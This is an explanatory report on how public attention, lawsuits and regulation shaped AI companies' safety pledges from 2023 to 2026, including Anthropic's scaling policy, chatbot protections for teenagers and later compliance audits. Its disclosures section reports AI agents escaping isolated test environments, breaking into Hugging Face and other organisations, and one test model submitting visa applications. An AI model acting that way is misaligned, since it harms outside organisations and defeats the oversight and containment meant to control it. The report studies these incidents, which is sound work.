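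Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023 is a less clear counterexample. It set out safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stronger precautions as models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause if the precautions weren't ready, but dropped that promise in February 2026. No scandal had prompted the policy, and no campaign had demanded anything so technical. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and they hoped competitors would adopt similar rules. But AI was in the news constantly that year, Anthropic had just made its commitments to the White House, and the British government was asking companies to set out their safety policies before a summit in November. Anthropic's own beliefs probably account for most of the policy's content, while public and official attention may have affected its timing.

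### Teenagers and chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with one of the characters. Around the time the suit became public, the company announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. It later added a separate model for teenagers and a weekly activity report for parents.

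On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI published a post the same day admitting that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. It also promised parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations.

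Character.AI went much further on 29 October 2025, announcing that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. This removed the main product for those users, although the company said they made up less than a tenth of its users.

The founders' beliefs explain very little here, since OpenAI's charter is about artificial general intelligence and doesn't mention lonely teenagers. Litigation is a much stronger alternative explanation to public attention, because these suits could have been expensive even without newspaper coverage. But the effects of the two are hard to separate. The complaints quoted long passages from the conversations, newspapers printed them, and the parents gave interviews and testified before the Senate. A lawsuit of this kind is also a way of getting attention, as the interviewee who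 worried about embarrassing documents had recognized.

Regulators and lawmakers were also acting. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and on the 28th two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

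Character.AI introduced inexpensive measures almost immediately after the first wave of coverage, but took a year to adopt a restriction that meant giving up a group of customers. By then a federal judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's suit and lawmakers were threatening to impose the same restriction. This sequence suggests that coverage may be enough to get a company to add a warning, while giving up customers takes a legal threat. With one company this is only a guess, and Google gave up Maven in under three months without any such threat, though its staff could damage Google in a way that teenagers' parents could not damage Character.AI.

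#### Why some pledges were more concrete

A parent can check within minutes whether ChatGPT becomes unavailable at 10 p.m., but outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has done enough research on risks to society. Companies could tell from the deaths of Setzer and Raine whom to protect and roughly from what, whereas they could learn neither from the extinction statement. Harm to identifiable people may lead to more concrete pledges than general fear does.

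Maven doesn't fit this explanation, since the protesters named no victims and still got Google to give up a particular contract. Floyd was a named victim, but not of facial recognition. In both cases, as in the teenagers', critics could point to something the company could stop doing, such as renewing a contract or selling to a certain kind of customer. In 2023, critics had no such target, and the companies promised to do more of several good things. A general fear can still lead to fairly exact rules, as it did with Anthropic's policy and the Seoul commitments, but in those cases people who worked on the technology had written down in advance which tests would matter.

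A concrete pledge can still protect people poorly. A teenager can open a second account or lie about their age, and IBM built a face-matching system for a government while, by its own account, complying with the wording of its promise. The pattern fits one prediction of the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, that coverage works better against faults that hurt a product's own users than against dangers to other people. OpenAI took five weeks to give parents controls they could use, whereas fear of catastrophe had produced only a list of intentions in the nearly eight months between ChatGPT's release and the White House meeting.

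## The 2026 record: pledges weakened, then renewed under alarm

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew one of the few precise promises that fear of catastrophe had produced. Over the next seven months, four AI companies admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In September, Anthropic and five other companies signed new safety promises at the White House. We can therefore compare the same companies before and after these admissions, with mostly the same people in charge.

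### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the pause in Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy as a commitment to stop both development and deployment. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that requirement.

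Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post. It had hoped that its danger thresholds would persuade others as well as restrain the company. When a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, for example, Anthropic would add its own precautions and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to do the same. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too crude to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models arrive before such trials finish.

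The other two reasons concerned governments. Anthropic wrote that politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to take the strictest precautions alone. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its highest safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

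Anthropic repeatedly cited competition. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

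Some of these reasons justify dropping a pause better than others. Ambiguous tests are a reason to rewrite the thresholds, but they had not made the policy unworkable, since Anthropic said it had been adding precautions whenever it was in doubt. The argument from competition is stronger, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful competitor takes its place. But it holds only if the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, which Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing. It also applies less to short pauses, since a company with a six-month lead could stop for three months and still be ahead.

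The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and a separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The policy adds a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself on. Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, although Anthropic's models at the time did not yet require this review. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

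The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the change broke its commitments, and that some now considered AI companies' safety promises worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so changing it broke no rule. But people who had relied on the pause, perhaps including employees who joined because of it, had reason to feel misled.

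Competitors had already made their own promises conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the decision. Google DeepMind likewise said in its framework that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every company sets such conditions, they can all drop their precautions without breaking a promise.

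In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies weaken voluntary commitments when a law becomes unlikely, because the rule no longer threatens them. Anthropic named the political climate as a reason for weakening its own, but it complained that governments would not impose rules on its competitors. That makes it more like DuPont, whose pledge to give up CFCs helped bring about a stricter treaty.

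### The disclosures

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told the police but didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software when they escaped from an environment that should have been isolated. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that nobody at OpenAI knew for several days.

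According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the immediate harm was limited, but researchers had worried for years about an AI system escaping its makers' control, and many people called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI came under pressure to explain the attack. By 24 July other AI executives were demanding more details, and on 29 July *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's long account with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, alongside reports by two independent research firms.

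OpenAI admitted in its report that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation run, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first viewed the problem as a security failure and later concluded that its models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. The change matters because a stronger test environment would fix a security failure but leave the models just as willing to break rules.

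Other companies then found incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Google disclosed one on 18 September, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Most of the dates below come from *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026).

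| Company and target | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July, with warning signs in late May | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | 5 days after the victim's disclosure; about 8 weeks after the first signs | Published a technical report on 26 August |
| Anthropic: three organisations | In earlier test runs | 30 July | Unclear | Searched its old test runs and contacted the organisations |
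| Meta: one company | In earlier tests | 5 August | Unclear | Blamed an error in how the test was set up |
| Google: three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months | Confirmed the incidents after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI: an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days | Said its models "took actions we did not intend" |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Before its review found them | 25 September | Unclear | Paused training of its most advanced models the next day |

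The incidents differed in seriousness. OpenAI found that its agents had used publicly available information in unexpected ways on the American websites it named, but it found no sign of a break-in. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. The Australian breach exposed no personal information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Albanese himself made the breach public after a phone call with Sam Altman.

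The table also doesn't show when each company first learned of an incident, so a long delay before disclosure may reflect late discovery. OpenAI, for example, may have discovered the Australian breach only during its summer review. Even so, a researcher counting news stories in June would have found none of these incidents, although at least four had already happened (Google's three and the Australian one).

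Google's and Meta's incidents occurred in tests run by Irregular, a security start-up that also worked with Anthropic. Irregular said Meta's incident involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's disclosure gave Meta reason to check its own tests and to expect that someone would find the incident anyway. One disclosure can therefore lead to another even without further public interest.

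Companies also responded to the alarm by opposing new rules. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, many signed a letter asking the American government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some people feared that these models, which their makers can't recall, would soon be able to carry out similar attacks. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not. On 27 July dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced an alliance to develop open tools for defending computers. Perrigo describes the campaign as a response to the fallout from the attack. The alliance may do useful work, but it also gave its members something to offer lawmakers instead of a restriction on their products.

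### Four leaders call for a slower pace

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat AI posed to humanity. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported on 12 September that the resignation and the Hugging Face attack had captured public attention. That morning Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of stronger models. He wrote that rogue agents might otherwise take over the entire internet, possibly within six months.

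Three competitors had agreed by the evening, according to Berkowitz's (2026) hour-by-hour account, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed working through. Such agreement is easy to give. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause but founded an AI company the same year.

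In February Anthropic had argued that one company couldn't stop unless its competitors did too, and Amodei's September call for a slower pace kept that condition. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over companies in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and argued that American companies therefore couldn't slow much unless China did too. Public alarm had not changed this reasoning, but it had made other leaders willing to say they would slow down together.

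Anthropic made one promise that depended on nobody else. It would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Under February's policy, outsiders would at most review a report Anthropic had written. Evaluators working inside the company can also see work the report leaves out and ask the engineers about it.

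Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testing can't change a company's behaviour by itself. Bogen said someone must also set standards, tell outsiders about failed checks and require the company to fix the problems. The nuclear industry's inspectors had most of these powers, but the Peach Bottom plant still resisted them for years.

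### OpenAI pauses

OpenAI made the most expensive change in conduct. On 26 September, a day after disclosing that its agents had visited government websites, it paused the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said the model was much better at completing tasks but that it had to weigh this improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

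In February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI had now done so, with no law requiring it and no matching pause by its competitors. OpenAI's pause seems to have been short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November. Anthropic also released a stronger model that month. There is no public sign that the companies followed the call for a slower pace, but the releases don't prove that the call was empty, since a company can release one model while developing the next more slowly than it could.

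### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-sided "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, did not sign.

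The document has four main points. Each company is to adopt strong internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't. An independent outside auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board is to review the results. The 2023 commitments did not cover hacking by AI models in this form. The companies had worried mainly about people using models for cyberattacks, so the summer's incidents clearly affected the content of the new promises.

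Companies that break the pledges in the voluntary AI accord face no penalty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. As in the chemical and nuclear industries, though, a shared reputation gives each company too little reason to take precautions itself.

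Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked over. The document said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but on the same day Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. The AI auditors had no equivalent of the regulator that the nuclear inspectors could rely on, which had the power to close a plant.

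*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) pointed out that companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what the agreement contained. Anthropic, for instance, had set out a role for outside reviewers in February.

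The White House had already taken a voluntary approach in June, before the alarm, when the president issued an order inviting companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. The summer's events led the White House to ask companies for more promises, but it still did not propose to make them mandatory.

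### From October to December

Trump gave the agreement to the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action came in October, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The group told AI companies to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or companies that avoided responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

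The summer's long delays make this a sensible demand, but the warning included no penalty. On 15 October the group adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological dangers and control of AI models. The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, Stan reports. One of its vice-chairs was to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of incidents.

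The Joint Commitment had set no dates, but on 3 December the group and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

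Dates make the promises easier to check. A reporter can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor, whereas the September promise had no clear deadline. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they will audit, and each company will write its own standards. There is no deadline for finishing the audits or publishing the findings. If a company's standards require only a process for reviewing dangerous behaviour, its auditors could end up checking paperwork, as the chemical industry's did.

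By early December, then, the companies had acted on the promises unevenly:

- **Disclosure.** Companies had revealed many incidents, though Google needed a newspaper's question and Albanese announced the Australian breach.
- **Pausing.** OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and delayed one release, neither of which it had promised beforehand.
- **Audits and board committees.** Companies had agreed on dates, and none of those dates had yet arrived.
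- **A slower pace across the industry.** The leaders had endorsed the idea, but the Joint Commitment contains no limit on speed.

### How much of this did public attention cause?

The order of events fits the view that public attention mattered, since danger alone was evidently not enough. Google's models broke into three companies in May and OpenAI's entered the Australian portal in June, before Hugging Face spoke up. The public learned of these incidents only afterwards, and OpenAI continued the tests in which it had seen models escape.

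Anthropic's review of its old test runs is more informative. The review found break-ins that had already happened, and OpenAI's announcement, rather than a new incident at Anthropic, gave the company a reason to look for them. Employees had similarly told Wang and colleagues that they used other companies' public failures to get management's attention.

But news can affect a company by informing it as well as by embarrassing it. Anthropic might have searched its records just as carefully if OpenAI had warned it privately. Its decision to publish the results is harder to explain that way, since it could have told only the three organisations. Anthropic may have published them because it feared a leak, wanted to look more open than OpenAI, or believed other developers needed to know.

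Google provides the clearest evidence that press coverage caused a disclosure. It stayed silent for almost two months after OpenAI's announcement, even as Anthropic and Meta described similar incidents. It confirmed its own incidents when a newspaper asked. Heavy coverage of AI in general had not been enough to prompt the disclosure. That took a reporter who already knew what to ask, though Google might have planned to disclose the incidents later anyway.

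The causes of OpenAI's pause are harder to identify because the incidents attracted publicity and also provided new evidence of danger. A company sincere about safety might stop training after learning that its agents had entered government websites, even if no newspaper found out. OpenAI paused two days after Albanese's complaint, one day after announcing what its own review had found, and three days before the White House meeting.

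OpenAI's responses to two sets of staff warnings offer a rough comparison. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, employees had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models and executives had pushed for faster testing, according to a *New York Times* report described by Duball. In September, researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and the company delayed it. Staff warnings alone can't explain the delay, because OpenAI had disregarded earlier ones. Executives may have listened the second time because the public was watching, or because the first warning had turned out to be right.

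Asked about the delay on 29 September, Altman said that OpenAI had to make confident arguments for safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". Rugaber and colleagues likewise describe the White House meeting as aimed at Americans' fears about AI. Those fears went well beyond rogue agents. At the same meeting, companies agreed to do more for communities that objected to data centres, and Trump predicted that the centres would become very popular. Some of the pressure behind the Joint Commitment may therefore have come from people worried about their electricity bills.

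#### Proposals that came before the alarm

Many of the ideas raised in September were not new. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN's reporting, traces those talks to an essay Hassabis published in mid-July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure can't have inspired the essay. Demonstrators had also marched through San Francisco on 11 July to demand an end to the AI race.

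On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Their petition preceded September's headlines, which weakens the case that those headlines created the demand for a slowdown. But it came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so it isn't evidence of what staff would have done without the July alarm. Some employees surely held these views already, and the attack gave them a good moment to organise.

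The content of the promises thus seems to owe much to people who had long been thinking about the problem. Public attention more plausibly explains why four competing leaders endorsed the same idea on the same day. When Hassabis proposed an industry body in July, no similar set of endorsements followed. By 12 September, a leader who stayed silent would have stood out.

#### Share sales, elections and lawsuits

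Two stock-market listings were also approaching, one of them Anthropic's. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its products could lead to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company going public has to tell investors about serious risks, and if an incident surfaced after the sale, people who had bought shares could sue. Anthropic therefore had a reason to be open in July that had little to do with public attention. The listing explains Amodei's essay much less well, because a slower pace might reduce the profits that investors were paying for.

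OpenAI had also been expected to go public, but Altman said in an interview released on 12 September that it would not do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. If that was the real reason, the postponement was one of the year's most expensive safety decisions. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and they may cite safety because it reflects best on them.

The congressional elections of 3 November were the other deadline. Berkowitz, writing 51 days before the vote, reported that lawmakers had noticed they could win support by cracking down on AI and were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that the industry might have to put safety first in public to forestall regulation on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected "an election-season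 psyop" or an attempt at regulatory capture, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

OpenAI's pause two weeks later partly met that challenge. The companies also accepted the December deadlines a month after the vote, which is some evidence against an explanation based only on the election. But after the election, OpenAI still faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and bills to regulate the strongest models were still before Congress when the companies agreed to hire their auditors.

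## Audits of whether AI companies kept their word

Outside auditors hired under the December deadlines may get to see internal records. Almost everyone who has checked the companies' earlier promises has had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. Academics and nonprofits have used these disclosures to grade the companies on the 2023 White House commitments, the 2024 Seoul commitments and their safety practices in general.

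### The White House commitments, question by question

Wang and colleagues graded the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the text of the commitments. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

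One question is whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, on evidence that they assessed safety before launching a model and let staff use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe had written about an AI ethics engineering team it set up four years earlier, but got no point because it published nothing that clearly showed the team had any power. OpenAI and Anthropic also failed. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of an empowered team, though the company may still have one.

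Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent in the published abstract, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, with 11 scoring zero. A table in the longer version puts that average at 23 percent because it gives Palantir full marks, although the text lists Palantir among the zeros. This discrepancy probably also explains most of the difference between the overall average of 52 percent in the abstract and 53 percent in the longer version.

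Yes-or-no scoring is simple but crude. Amazon described repeated tests of its models for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but no tests of whether a model could copy itself. It therefore scored zero on the question about covering all the listed risks, the same as companies that described no tests. Anthropic earned four points on the questions about labelling AI-generated sound and images because it makes no models that produce them. Without those four questions, its score would fall from 80 to 77 percent.

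The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Two extra months can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff for evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Inflection's result supports this, since it signed in July but scored only 37 percent. The other six early signatories, which averaged 74 percent, are all leading developers and belong to an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Membership raised their scores because it counted as evidence of sharing information, but it affected only two of the 30 questions.

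The July signatories could also object to their grades, because Wang and colleagues graded every company on its flagship model, while the July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had changed what a company did, because the company may have been doing the same work before it signed.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

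The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and 12 of the 20 had published a frontier safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having broken their promise. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The two missing from that list are almost certainly IBM and Samsung, which had published what METR (2025), in an earlier edition, called "similar documents". By June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework.

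The Seoul signatories also promised to stop work on a model that proved too dangerous. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks, from fewer than a third of the 20 signatories, contained both.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, but a company could have scored 54 percent by copying the best existing provision on each criterion. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is still a conflict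 of interest.

Many of the frameworks are so vague that they would be hard to break. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and all 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company promises to prevent "severe" harm without defining "severe", an auditor can't tell whether it has broken the promise.

xAI provides a rare clear breach. It had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds. The final version, published in August 2025, left them out, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

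### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on much more than their formal promises. Its 37 indicators range from safety tests and whistleblower protection to military work and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The nonprofit's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in up to six areas, depending on their expertise, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas.

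Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The headline finding that no company did better than a C+ depended on 0.04 of a point, because Anthropic's average was 2.66 and a B− starts at 2.7 on the American scale.

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

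A company can weaken a promise before it has to keep it, and then comply fully with the weaker version. An auditor who checks conduct only against the company's current framework will miss this. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a record of each change and the reason for it, because outsiders otherwise find it hard to distinguish a retreat from a reasonable correction.

### Disclosure and conduct

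The amount a company publishes about safety is not a reliable measure of how well it behaves. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the systems. Some of those developers had probably run tests and kept the results private, but customers can't tell which.

An audit of documents can miss incidents that a company has not disclosed. The Future of Life Institute's index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. But in late May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI had let an evaluation continue after seeing models escape from the test environment. The reviewers could not have known this because OpenAI had not told the public.

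The four highest-ranked companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are also the four whose models are known to have broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These four build some of the most capable models, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI searched their own records for incidents, so the overlap doesn't mean that high grades go to careless companies. A company with a failing grade may have had similar incidents without finding or reporting them.

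Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised to report publicly on their models but never otherwise promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their word. They argue that it is fair to ask for proof because the commitments were prominent and meant to earn public trust. This is a good argument for grading disclosure, but a company with a low grade may have kept its promises.

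#### When secrecy is sensible

Companies have the strongest case for secrecy about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. The Future of Life Institute does not grade this kind of security because companies rarely disclose enough about it. Wang and colleagues argue that others could probably say more without much danger, since at least one company had met each of their three criteria on the subject. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, which is of little use to a thief.

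Some companies scored zero for more innocent reasons. Wang and colleagues graded Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, so guarding them makes little sense. The promise still covered Meta's unreleased models. Other signatories largely don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should tailor commitments to each company's business.

#### The graders' own views

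Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. That indicator can't have mattered much, because Z.ai received a D− even though its chief executive was the only one who had signed.

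Other researchers have ranked the companies similarly to the institute. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, and Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic and OpenAI there. The comparison with Stelling and colleagues is not fully independent, because the index borrows SaferAI's criteria for judging frameworks and some of its evidence, though not its scores. The severity of the grades is more open to doubt, because a panel less worried about catastrophe could have given Anthropic a B on the same evidence.

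Companies' rankings also depend on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues, who looked only at frameworks, scored Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind because Meta's text was more explicit about possible disasters and about monitoring after release. The institute, which also considered research and the companies' records, ranked Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It releases its models' weights, so its customers can add "the specific safety controls their context requires". The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once they have the weights. But Mistral also did badly on standard safety benchmarks, and a company that releases open models can still publish a safety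 framework, as Meta had done.

### Do companies keep the promises people notice?

None of these audits measured how much public attention each promise received, so they cannot show whether companies keep famous promises better than obscure ones. The White House scores by type of commitment, taken here from Wang and colleagues' data, provide only suggestive evidence.

| Commitment | Average score | Part that most companies met | Part that fewest met |
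|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Marking images (15 of 16) | Marking sound (14) |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Results of safety evaluations (5) |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering safety teams (2) |
| Sharing information | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing non-public information with government (2) |
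| Testing models for dangers | 35% | Using outside testers (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Applying AI to society's problems | 35% | Supporting such research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing scheme (7) | Starting a new scheme (4) |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Securing the weights (4) | Detecting insider threats (1) |

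Companies averaged 35 percent on testing for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which were prominent in the 2023 debate. They averaged about the same on rewarding people who report flaws, a subject few people outside the field follow. If attention were the main influence, they should have done well on testing. The labelling scores fit the idea better, since fake images were in the news, but half the companies got those points because they make no image-generating models. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

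Self-interest explains the scores better than how well known each commitment was. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which helps sell them, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. Both disclosures fall under the same commitment, so how well known it was can't explain the gap. Companies also found it much easier to join a forum than to give a government information they had not already made public.

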